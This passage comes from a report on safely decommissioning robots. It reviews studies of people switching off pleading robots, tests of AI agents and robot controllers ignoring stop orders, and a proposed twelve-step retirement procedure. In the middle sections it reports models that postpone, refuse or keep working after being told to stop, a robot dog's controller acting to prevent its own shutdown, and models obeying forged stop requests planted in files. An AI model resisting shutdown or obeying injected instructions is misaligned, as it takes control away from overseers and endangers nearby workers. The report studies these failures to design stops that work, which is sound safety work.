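Supervisors may also trust a robot after they have seen it fail. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide 26 volunteers to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although they could have left the way they came in. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave by the door they knew.

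Members of the same team got a different result with a virtual maze. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner found that people whom the robot had guided poorly trusted it much less and were less likely to use it again. The smoke and alarm may explain the difference, since people in an apparent emergency have little time to reconsider. The volunteers in the building may also have assumed that whoever put an emergency robot there had tested it.

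Other experiments show that people sometimes follow a robot against their own judgment. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes one in which a robot gave participants unethical instructions, and most of them hesitated and then obeyed. In another, people changed their answers in memory and attention tasks because a robot suggested it, and the robot persuaded them more easily when it acted as an equal than when it had power over them.

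A technician who knows a robot cell well has better grounds for doubting the robot than a visitor in a smoky corridor does. A contractor who comes to dismantle an unfamiliar robot is more like the visitor, and may trust a green light or a "safe" message on a screen. The start-up test in lockout/tagout partly guards against this because it does not rely on what the robot displays.

### Switching off a robot that objects

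In three experiments, researchers had a robot plead to stay on and observed whether people switched it off. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) describes the earliest. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues added a comparison group whose robot stayed silent (*Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, 2018). Őrsi and colleagues told participants in advance to switch the robot off.

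| | Bartneck and colleagues | Horstmann and colleagues | Őrsi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 38 | 85 | 106 |
| Robot | iCat, a 38 cm robot with a movable face | Nao, a small humanoid | Nao |
| What the experimenter said | "Switch it off", at the moment of shutdown | "You can switch it off if you like", at the moment of shutdown | "Switch it off when you finish", before the task |
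| Did the robot object? | Always | With 43 people | Always |
| Left the robot on | Nobody | 13 of 43 after an objection, 1 of 42 without one | 35 of 106 |
| Average time taken | 11.8 to 34.5 seconds, depending on the robot's behaviour | 10.0 seconds after an objection, 4.7 without one | 19.6 seconds |

Bartneck and colleagues had each person play the logic game Mastermind with a robot for eight minutes and then switch it off. The robot gave either good or poor advice, and did so either politely or insistently. Participants knew that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality, which makes the experiment closer to retiring a robot than to an ordinary stop. They took longest to switch off the robot that gave good advice politely, at 34.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.8 seconds for the one that gave poor advice insistently.

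These averages are imprecise. Only eight people met the clever, polite robot, and their times varied so widely that the true average could plausibly be anywhere between about 15 and 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results. Timing also continued until the participant had turned a dial all the way to "off", so the times include any spent listening to the robot.

Horstmann and colleagues provide the best evidence that a robot's objection to being switched off affects how people respond, because they randomly assigned participants to a robot that objected or one that stayed silent. Nearly all participants were students. Each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week and answering questions. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With some participants, the robot replied that it was scared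 of not waking up again.

Those who left the robot on gave reasons such as pity, respect for what it had said and fear of doing something wrong. Some pointed out that they had been given a choice. Technicians ordered to shut down a factory robot are not given that choice, so the share of participants who left Nao on (30%) is a poor estimate of how many technicians would refuse.

The delay may be more relevant to a factory. An arm moving at 250 mm per second, the speed limit for manual mode, would travel about 1.3 metres in the extra 5.3 seconds that people took after an objection. People took longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a robot that had been businesslike suddenly pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea conflicted with the impression these people had formed of the robot. Industrial robots are normally businesslike too, so an unexpected appeal from one might be especially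 distracting. But nobody in the experiment was in danger, and a technician who saw a colleague about to be hit would have a much stronger reason to act.

Many participants also struggled to use the switch, although the experimenter had shown them that a short press on Nao's button produced a status report and that holding it down shut the robot off. Of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off, 35 needed more than one attempt, and eight of those needed between four and seven. The experimenter had to help eleven people. An industrial emergency stop works with a single push, but other robots may need a long press or a menu to shut down. People who have been shown how only once may not manage it under pressure.

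Őrsi and colleagues gave students a clearer instruction to switch the robot off. The students guided Nao across a board of tiles and then reached for its switch, as they had agreed to do. The robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." A third of the students did not switch it off at that point. Those who liked robots were more likely to leave it on, as were those who became tense at its request.

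That figure probably overstates disobedience, because it appears to include people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching Nao off would not harm it, and the paper's description suggests that they then switched it off. The experiment also had no group with a silent robot, so it cannot show how many people would have hesitated anyway.

Giving people authority over the robot had a limited effect. Some participants acted as its supervisor, some as its equal, and others only talked to it, but about the same share of each group left it on. Supervisors who refused the robot's request did so faster, while those who accepted it took longer. Being made supervisor may therefore speed up some decisions without making the right decision more likely.

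All 38 people in the 2007 experiment switched the robot off, even though it begged them not to. The true refusal rate is therefore probably below 8%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why a third of people held back in the 2024 experiment. The timing of the order may explain the difference, since Bartneck and colleagues gave it at the moment of shutdown, whereas Őrsi and colleagues gave it before the task began. The robots, countries and ways of counting refusals also differed, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

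A robot may not need to look human to have such effects. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues compared a small humanoid with a non-humanoid robot, both of which protested aloud against a command. Their initial results showed no significant difference in how people behaved. This suggests that a company should pay attention to what any talking robot says during a shutdown, including one that looks like a machine, though it does not prove that appearance is irrelevant.

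### An arm that collapses or folds

Robots can also unsettle people without speaking. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes while a tabletop robot arm appeared to follow their work. Each student then pressed the power switch. For half of them, all the motors lost power at once. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before losing power.

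Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the sudden shutdown described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only three of the 20 who saw the arm fold used such terms, while most of the others said it had gone to sleep or returned to its place. Oberlender and Erel measured how people interpreted the shutdown but did not test whether it would make them slower to switch off a robot the next time.

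One student said the arm "collapsed", so it evidently slumped when its motors lost power. Most factory arms have brakes that hold them still, so a technician would not normally see this. The finding is more relevant to a humanoid whose limbs go slack. A controlled fold works like a category 1 stop, so people must keep clear until it finishes.

### Drills, silent robots and a second person

Some experimental evidence supports drills with staged faults as one safeguard for supervisors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automatic adviser. Those who experienced the adviser's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. This exposure reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Whether the effect lasts for months or carries over to a robot cell remains to be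 tested.

A company could stage faults in a simulator, or on a real robot with its arm supported and everyone out of reach. It should record which faults people miss and how long they take to stop the robot. A few drills give only a rough estimate of how reliable someone is. A supervisor who catches 18 of 20 staged faults scores 90%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. Drills should also include the full shutdown, because many people in the Nao experiment pressed the button incorrectly.

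The evidence also directly supports preventing a robot from commenting on its own shutdown, because 30% of people left Nao on when it objected and only 2% did when it didn't. A buyer could require the manufacturer to disable speech, except warnings about physical hazards, as soon as anyone begins a shutdown. This would cost little, so it may be worthwhile even if trained technicians are less susceptible to objections than students.

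Adding a second person may not make supervision more reliable. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Two people who watch the same screen may make the same mistake, or each may rely on the other.

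A second person is more likely to help if the two people have different tasks. At a planned shutdown, one could give the order and confirm that it is safe to carry out, while the other operates the switch. The experimenter in Őrsi and colleagues' study played a similar part to the first person when participants were unsure. None of the experiments described here compared this arrangement with a lone technician or tested an observer with a separate stop control, so the case for such an observer still rests on accidents.

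## Tests of whether AI controllers stop when told to

A robot with an AI controller can keep moving even when a supervisor notices a fault at once and orders it to stop, because the order may have to pass through a learned model before it reaches the motors. *VITA-E* (2025) describes a robot whose model turns a spoken "Stop!" into a halt command. Its designers trained the model by inserting such interruptions at random points in recorded movements. If the model fails to produce the command, the spoken order presumably has no effect on the robot's arm.

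In such a design, safety depends partly on the model stopping the robot when told to. This matters most at retirement, when the fence and light beams are gone and the crew may need movements that the model has rarely performed. Until the robot is isolated from power, someone may be standing near a machine that stops only if its model responds correctly.

### Stop requests in the middle of a task

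The largest body of evidence comes from software. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that work as agents, carrying out a task through a series of commands. The study cut each recording of such work at a chosen point, added a request to stop and recorded the model's response.

The study used 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and a coding assistant). Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of the 150 tasks, for a total of 63,000 trials. The requests were a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production outage, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the computing budget was nearly used up.

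The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first check who had sent the request to stop. A program outside the model checked this by verifying a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Checking was optional, and a model that stopped without checking still complied.

Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or issued more task commands. Non-compliance was highest on Terminal-Bench 2, at 3.6%, followed by SWE-chat at 1.4% and SWE-bench Verified at 0.8%. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set.

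These rates exclude empty or malformed replies, in which the model neither stopped nor continued the task. A safety engineer would count those as failures, because a robot may not halt when its model returns such a reply. On that stricter count, the models stopped in only 90.3% of the Terminal-Bench 2 trials and about 97% of the others.

Most non-compliant models on the two benchmarks simply continued the task. Only 17% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified and 29% on Terminal-Bench 2 were explicit postponements or refusals, compared with 70.5% on SWE-chat. A monitoring program that looked for refusals would therefore have missed most of the failures on the benchmarks.

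The effect of the wording depended on the task set. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop but only 2.4% of emergency halts from an overseer. On Terminal-Bench 2, it failed to comply with 3.5% of plain requests and 8.6% of emergency halts. In some responses, models took the budget warning as a reason to hurry, as when Kimi K3 wrote: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." A robot's model might respond to a low-battery warning in the same way, so a stop order should not also mention a shortage.

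Compliance also varies between models from the same company. In a smaller test with a plain request and no signature check, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44% of 50 tasks and its Opus 5 in none. A company that updates a robot's model shortly before retiring the robot can't rely on stop tests of the old version.

### Checking who sent the order

The researchers had earlier run the same six requests on the two benchmarks without a way to check the sender. Every model had a higher non-compliance rate without the check on at least one benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate was 47.5% without the check, compared with 11.7% with it, and Fable 5's was 23.0%, compared with zero.

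Those figures exaggerate the difference, because empty and malformed replies counted as non-compliant in the runs without the check but not in the main runs. The table avoids this by counting every reply on Terminal-Bench 2 that did not register a stop. Its last column shows how often each model obeyed a fake stop request that the researchers planted in a file or query result, again with no check available.

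| Model | No stop registered, with check | No stop registered, without check | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 |

Six of the seven models still did worse without the check. The seventh, DeepSeek, did much better without it, possibly because the check came with formatting rules that DeepSeek often broke.

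Without a check on whether stop orders were genuine, the models that most reliably obeyed real ones also tended to obey fake ones. Obeying a fake stop order can cause an accident, such as a humanoid robot falling over. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, found that unverified safety warnings could halt simulated household robots. Written instructions to distrust such warnings also made the models less responsive to real hazards. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying warnings outside the model.

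Models sometimes failed to comply even after the check had confirmed the sender. This happened in 60.8% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some of these may have been mistakes. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses whose reasons the researchers could classify, the model accepted the order but chose the command for postponing. On a robot, that mistake could leave the arm moving, as a refusal would.

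An optional check also offers little protection if the model seldom uses it. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in 99.7% of its Terminal-Bench 2 trials but confirmed who sent the request in only 6.9%. If some of the requests had been forged, it might have obeyed many of those too.

### The dispute over causes

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Researchers disagree about what causes such behaviour.

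Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier software test in which a model had to solve a series of maths problems but learned that its machine would shut down before it could submit the answers. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance to allow the shutdown, and it complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 100% when they added that shutdown took priority over all other instructions, and was also 100% when the shutdown came after the model had finished its task. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the results better than a drive for self-preservation.

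Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work everywhere. Even in the same test, zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, which gives Palisade's side of the dispute, reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but often did not eliminate it. The Google DeepMind team also tried Palisade's instructions and found them less effective than its own.

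A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that a clear instruction may only outweigh, rather than remove, the model's reasoning that staying on would help it finish the task, and that developers could not write such an instruction for every situation. Another commenter replied that the results show only that the model was trying to finish its assigned task, and are not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

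In both accounts, an unfinished task is a source of trouble, so it would make sense to cancel the robot's task before ordering a planned shutdown. The software trials offer some support for this, because non-compliance was lowest on all three sets with the request that announced a cancelled task.

Those trials can't settle the dispute, however, because their instructions listed postponing and refusing as options and did not give stopping priority over the task. Some of the non-compliance may be due to these instructions, so a robot's stop command should not give the model an option to postpone.

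### From software agents to robot arms

Biyani and colleagues blocked all task commands during their tests, so a recorded stop shows how the model replied but not whether any process ended. A software agent stops when it issues no more commands, but a robot arm has momentum and may be holding a load. Many robot models also send movements in batches, so an arm might complete the current batch after the model has accepted an order to stop.

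Robot models can also fail to stop for reasons unrelated to priorities or self-preservation. In *DeRail* (2026), researchers trained a model that controls a robot arm on the instruction "remain still" and then gave it that instruction in the middle of a task. It often failed to stop, and if the camera showed the gripper close to an object, it tended to grasp the object. The researchers suggest that this comes from the training demonstrations, in which a gripper near an object almost always picks it up.

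The models had more trouble following instructions that changed late in a task. In one simulated test, a model completed the new task 90% of the time when the instruction changed after 10 steps, but only 34% of the time when it changed after 25. The test measured switching tasks rather than stopping, but a crew is also likely to shout "stop" late in a movement, when the danger becomes obvious.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, studied simulated robot arms controlled by models trained not to perform a particular task. Some models did not complete the task when starting from the beginning but finished it when they took over partway through. Others left it unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding, which shows that a robot can abandon its task and still injure someone below.

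The researchers then trained a model to hold the arm still and keep its grip. After a takeover, the trained model completed the forbidden task 1.3% of the time, down from 99.7%, with no recorded drops. The researchers used the method only for tasks where holding still was acceptable. It does not replace isolation, because the motors stay on.

Even small failure rates matter when people give many stop orders. Suppose a plant gives 20 a day through a model that fails 0.8% of the time:

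20 × 0.008 = 0.16 failures a day, or about one every six days

At a failure rate of 3.6%, the controller would fail to stop about once every day and a half. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has shown that rates from software tasks apply to robots. Repeating the order may not help much, because if the gripper's position caused the first failure, the model will receive nearly the same image the second time.

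Testing can't easily rule out such failures. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails to obey fewer than one in 1,000 stop commands, a company would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, in conditions like those of the real job. The model might also behave differently if it detected that it was being tested. AI judges rated the SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 transcripts as very likely to be evaluations, but were less certain about SWE-chat. Few companies would run that many trials on a robot they are about to scrap, so they need a stop mechanism that doesn't depend on the model.

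### A stop that does not depend on the model

When a stop order is sent over a network, ordinary software outside the model should verify the sender and halt the robot without going through the model. It can inform the model afterwards. The order's digital signature should also cover the robot's identity and the time, so that nobody can reuse an old message or send it to another machine. Restart orders need at least as strict a check, because a robot restarted by a forged order could crush someone who believes it has stopped.

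A physical stop button should work for anyone, since a person pinned by a robot arm can't produce a digital key. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the red button beside an escalator as the simplest kind of stop, one that anyone present may use without permission. It also describes how, in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes people passed him without pressing the marked button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. A dismantling crew therefore needs to practise using the stop, even if it is only a button.

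Spoken warnings are harder to handle, because a visitor who shouts "stop" cannot sign the command but may have seen a real danger. For an arm on a fixed base, a needless halt usually does little harm, so the robot could stop when anyone tells it to. A humanoid could instead sit down in a controlled way. Either response should run outside the main AI model.

The robot must also confirm that it has physically stopped. Sensors on the joints can show whether the arm is still moving, and a separate safety controller can cut the motor power if it is. If that controller waits half a second, an arm moving at 250 mm per second travels 125 mm, while one moving at 2 metres per second travels 1 metre. A low speed limit during retirement therefore reduces how far the arm moves before the controller acts. Someone should also check the load, since a stationary arm may be about to drop it.

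The robot needs a hardware stop that bypasses the model and its network, and people must keep clear of anything that could fall when the stop cuts the power. Perez analysed about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found that most incidents of physical harm where a stop was possible but absent lacked the technical means to stop the system. Two language models classified the incidents, so this finding is only a rough guide. A robot can lose its hardware stop at retirement, because the wiring may run through the fence or cabinet that the crew is removing. The crew should keep that circuit working, and test it after each change to the cell, until the robot is isolated.

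## A procedure for retiring a robot and for unexpected behaviour on the way

A working hardware stop protects a dismantling crew only until somebody has to reach into the robot. The crew also needs to know who is in charge, what to do in which order, and how to respond if the robot moves when it shouldn't. Nobody appears to have published a tested procedure for this. The procedure below draws on legal duties, manufacturers' instructions, and lessons from accidents and experiments, with proposals where those sources leave gaps.

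### The twelve steps

In the table, "law" means a binding rule in the place named, "evidence" means support from accidents, trials or simulations, and "proposal" means an untested judgment.

| Step | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide to retire the robot and name one person to lead the job | Accountable executive | Proposal |
| 2. Assess the risks of dismantling the robot where it now stands | Lead, with an engineer and a technician | Law in the EU (Directive 89/391/EEC on safety at work); OSHA advice on risk assessment in the US |
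| 3. Get the manufacturer's instructions for lifting, stored energy and scrapping | Engineer | Law in the EU (Directive 2009/104/EC on work equipment); proposal in the US |
| 4. Agree on the robot's end position and move it there | Engineer and technician | Proposal, based on manufacturers' shipping positions |
| 5. Cancel its tasks and withdraw its network access and credentials | Engineer | Proposal, with limited evidence from software trials and simulations |
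| 6. Shut it down in an orderly way | Technician | Law in the US (lockout rule) |
| 7. Isolate every energy source and lock it off | Technician | Law in the US (lockout rule) |
| 8. Support or restrain whatever can move, before removing any brake or motor | Technician and rigger | Law in the US (lockout rule, on stored energy); evidence from accidents |
| 9. Verify that the robot is safe to touch | Technician, then a second person | Law in the US for the first check; proposal for the second |
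| 10. Copy the logs | Engineer | Proposal |
| 11. Wipe the robot's data | Engineer | Law in the EU for personal data the company no longer needs; otherwise a proposal |
| 12. Scrap or sell the robot | Lead | Law for batteries and hazardous waste; proposal for passing on the robot's history |

The lead should have the authority to delay the job and should not be the manager waiting for the floor space. The news reports on the Fremont accident name nobody in this role.

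OSHA advises employers to write procedures for shutdowns, for emergencies and for complex jobs such as replacing or overhauling equipment. Retiring a robot involves a shutdown and a complex job, and sometimes an emergency. The engineer can find some of the material in the integrator's handbook, which under ISO's standard also covers lifting, hazardous energy and movement without drive power. The owner of an older robot may have to ask the manufacturer for these instructions in writing.

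A humanoid should be hanging from a hoist or lying in a cradle by the end of step 4, because a standing robot can fall if it loses a connection, as an early Digit did.

Step 5 also has to cover systems outside the robot. According to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls for AI agents may need to cut network links as well as stop the agent's own processes. In the article's example, a payment instruction that an agent has already sent may still go through after the agent stops. Similarly, a robot's fleet software can hold a movement command in a queue. The engineer therefore needs to clear the queue, revoke the robot's digital certificates and close the supplier's remote-support account.

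The opinion article *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, in Homeland Security News Wire, recommends a "stand-down drill" to confirm that an agent has lost its access and is doing nothing. For a robot, the engineer could make sure everyone is out of its reach, send it one harmless task from the fleet software and another from the supplier's account, and check that both fail.

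The second person in step 9 could take the list of energy sources from the risk assessment and find the lock, support or gauge reading for each one. This person should not simply watch the technician, because two-person crews in a flight simulation missed as much as individuals did.

Plans may also change during the work, for example if the hoist is unavailable and somebody suggests a forklift. Chemical plants handle such changes through "management of change", a written review before anyone alters the process. US law requires this for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. The review must cover the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, the new operating steps, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The law does not require this for robots, but the lead could check the same five points before accepting the forklift.

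The same reasoning applies to the robot's approval. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose a system for supervising robots after approval. They argue that once a robot's surroundings drift too far from the conditions in which it was tested, the company must approve it again, because the old test results are no longer a valid comparison. Removing the fence is a large change of this kind. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated their system empirically.

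### Exit states

Before step 4, the crew should know what the robot will do if someone withdraws its permission to move halfway through. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, calls for companies to define approved "exit states", the conditions a robot should reach when it loses permission, because stopping midway can create new risks. Losing permission is different from having a fault, since a robot can be moving safely without authority to continue. Control standards for batch processes and packaging machines may already define some exit states, but Gill-Lakhowal advises companies to check what those standards cover.

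Eide and Holt give the example of a robot that is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Under their six-step protocol, the robot:

1. switches to a restricted mode,
2. slows down,
3. returns the patient to a supported position,
4. asks a qualified person to take over,
5. makes a controlled stop if nobody does so in time, and
6. cuts its power immediately only for something like a collision or excessive force.

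The company must decide in advance who is qualified, how long the robot may wait and what happens if nobody comes. Eide and Holt say time limits depend on the task, and they offer none.

The same question arises on a smaller scale when an arm is folding into its shipping position. Stopping at once may leave it hanging over the crew's heads, but finishing the fold may bring it down on someone who has walked in. The plan should therefore state what the arm does at each stage of the movement.

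A test with a simulated excavator shows why checking a robot's permission only at the start is not enough. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026), researchers closed a dumping site 2.8 seconds after the excavator received the command to dump there. When the control system checked permission only as it issued the command, the excavator still tipped 1.23 cubic metres of soil into the closed site. A system that kept checking detected the closure in its next control cycle and stopped the machine. The simulation froze the excavator while the software worked out how to stop it, so the test leaves out a delay that a real machine would have.

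*NavGPT-3* (2026) describes a way to prevent a robot from acting on old commands. Each permission to move has a number, which increases whenever someone revokes or replaces the permission, and the robot ignores commands issued under an earlier number. A protective stop stays in force until someone or something explicitly clears it, and the robot then needs fresh sensor readings and a new permission before it can move. A buyer could ask for both features in the purchase contract.

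To test exit states, Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. The company should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. It makes sense to run these tests before the fence comes down. A few successful trials would not replace isolation.

### What to record

After a robot behaves unexpectedly, an investigator needs to know what it sensed, what it was told to do and what its motors did. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of systems that authorise robots' actions, lists records that would help, including snapshots of the evidence behind each decision, the versions of the model and the action, and a code for why the system allowed the action.

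For a robot near retirement, the recorder should also store the motor currents, the state of the brakes, the battery connection and every press of a stop button. If a joint moved while its motor drew no current, gravity or a spring probably moved it, but if the current rose before the joint moved, the cause was probably the control system.

Eide and Holt calculate that one reading per second for five years produces about 150 million entries for each quantity measured. Even so, one reading per second is too slow for this purpose, because an arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres between entries. A recorder could instead save detailed data and keep overwriting it until someone presses a stop. For a robot with 30 joints, four values per joint, 4 bytes per value and 1,000 readings a second:

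30 × 4 × 4 × 1,000 = 480,000 bytes per second, or about 290 megabytes for ten minutes

That would fit easily on a cheap memory card, though video would need more room. The recorder also needs its own small power reserve, because isolation disconnects the robot's battery.

Logs are more useful as evidence if nobody can alter them unnoticed. Eide and Holt call for time stamps from a trusted outside clock, a record of who has held the data, and protection such as hash chaining, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches.

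Copying the logs can put the crew at risk if it means reconnecting the battery after isolation. An engineer should copy most of the data before shutdown and the rest from the storage drive once the crew has removed it. If the drive works only inside the robot's computer, a separate bench supply can power that computer without powering the motors.

After making and checking the copy, the engineer can wipe camera recordings, maps of the building and network passwords from the robot. The company should postpone the wiping if anyone has been injured or a legal claim is likely, because a court may treat it as destruction of evidence.

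### Whether to keep the AI controller

The software that chose the robot's movements may be worth keeping after the robot is retired. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model that it has released publicly or that is in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model and writes a report on its deployment. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that this model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process.

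Anthropic's reasons include the loss to users, lost opportunities for research, and possible risks to AI safety and to the welfare of the models. Anthropic doesn't mention accident investigations, but its aim of not "irreversibly closing any doors" applies to them too. If another robot with the same controller injures someone next year, engineers will want to run that exact version again, which they can't do if the company has deleted every copy.

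There are also reasons to delete the robot's model. A stored copy could be stolen or reinstalled by mistake, and it might contain personal data. The robot's owner may have no right to keep a copy, or may never have had one if the model runs on the supplier's servers.

A reasonable compromise is to delete the controller from the robot and keep one sealed copy elsewhere. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so storage is not a serious obstacle. The copy should include the model's written instructions, the safety settings and the sensor calibration, since the weights alone won't reproduce the robot's behaviour. It should be kept until the last robot with that version has left service and the time limit for legal claims has passed.

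The purchase contract should state who keeps the copy. A young robot company may close before its robots wear out, and its promise to keep the copy would end with it, so an independent escrow agent would be safer. An owner could also borrow Anthropic's idea of a final report and interview the technicians, who know where the robot differed from its manual.

### Scrapping or selling

A buyer needs the robot's record of faults and repairs, including any unexplained movements. If the company can't explain a movement, it should sell the robot only for parts.

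US rules also affect the resale value of foreign-made humanoids. Since 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission has refused to authorise new models of foreign-made mobile robots, with some exceptions, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). Models authorised earlier can stay on the market, and a waiver permits certain software updates until at least 1 January 2029. A seller should tell the buyer that safety updates might end after that date.

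### Responding to unexpected behaviour

If a robot moves unexpectedly, the crew should first get people clear, then make the machine safe, preserve the evidence and find the cause. Someone who is not responsible for the production schedule should decide whether work may resume. That could be the safety manager, an engineer from another department or, in a small firm, the manufacturer's service engineer.

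In the first seconds, the cause of the movement may be unknown, so everyone should move out of the robot's reach and out from under any load. Someone should also press the hardware stop, unless cutting the power would drop the load or the robot on a person. The table lists what to do once the crew has a better idea of the cause.

| | Stored energy moved it | The control system commanded it | An AI controller kept going after a stop order |
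|---|---|---|---|
| First action | Move away, wait until it is still, then support it from a safe position | Press the emergency stop, then isolate the robot | Use a stop that bypasses the model, then isolate the robot |
| Who keeps clear | Anyone under the load or in line with a spring or hose | Anyone within reach of the robot or a machine linked to it | Anyone within reach, under a load or where the robot could fall |
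| What nobody touches | Brake releases, bolts, balancers, valves | Reset buttons, sensors, gates, the program | The network connection, the model's settings, the restart control |
| Who to call | Safety manager, rigger, manufacturer | Safety manager, controls engineer | Safety manager, controls engineer, supplier of the model |
| When work may resume | A second person has checked every energy source against the list | An engineer has found the cause and shown that the correction works | Dismantling: after verified isolation. Powered work: only after an explanation and new tests |

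If the robot has trapped someone, the crew should call the emergency services and follow the rescue method in the handbook instead of releasing a brake on impulse.

People may also be tempted to restrain a small robot by hand. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid's remote-control link reportedly failed, and the robot fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Several engineers tried to hold it and appeared to have trouble switching it off, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*. The account is based on videos and includes no confirmed cause. Because the robot was already on its back and could not fall further, a remote hardware stop would have been a good option if it had one.

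A robot that has stopped is not necessarily ready to continue. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task and resuming the task. A crew scrapping a robot usually needs only to remove the hazard. A person should make any decision to move the robot again. *Ignoring Robot Stops*, a support page from the manufacturer Universal Robots, tells users never to let software reset a protective stop automatically.

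### Who must hear about it, and when

The table separates proposed deadlines from legal ones. The legal deadlines apply to US workplaces. Other countries and driverless vehicles have different ones.

| Who must hear | Trigger | Proposed deadline | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone near the robot | A technician sees a danger and stops the job | Immediately | None |
| Safety manager | Any unexpected movement, failed stop, or missing lock or support | 15 minutes | None |
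| Accountable executive | An injury, movement after a confirmed shutdown or lockout, an AI controller that ignores a stop, or a dispute over a restart | 1 hour | None |
| Chair of the board committee | A death or life-threatening injury, movement after a confirmed shutdown or lockout, an AI controller that ignores a stop, or a decision to overrule the safety head | 24 hours | None |
| OSHA | A work-related death | As soon as the facts are clear | 8 hours |
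| OSHA | A work-related hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | The same day | 24 hours |

The proposed times are judgments, and all are counted from the event. They are short because the executive needs time to meet OSHA's eight-hour deadline, and because another crew may be about to do the same job on the same model. If the safety manager doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the technician should call the executive directly.

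Whoever takes the call should repeat the main facts back, because at Cruise some of the people who briefed officials said they had not known about the dragging. The executive should also name one person to deal with each regulator.

Eide and Holt treat the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it as something to measure. A company could measure this delay at each level of the ladder and include the results in the quarterly safety report. The committee would then see whether calls are late without waiting for a serious accident to reveal it.

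### A humanoid that moves after shutdown

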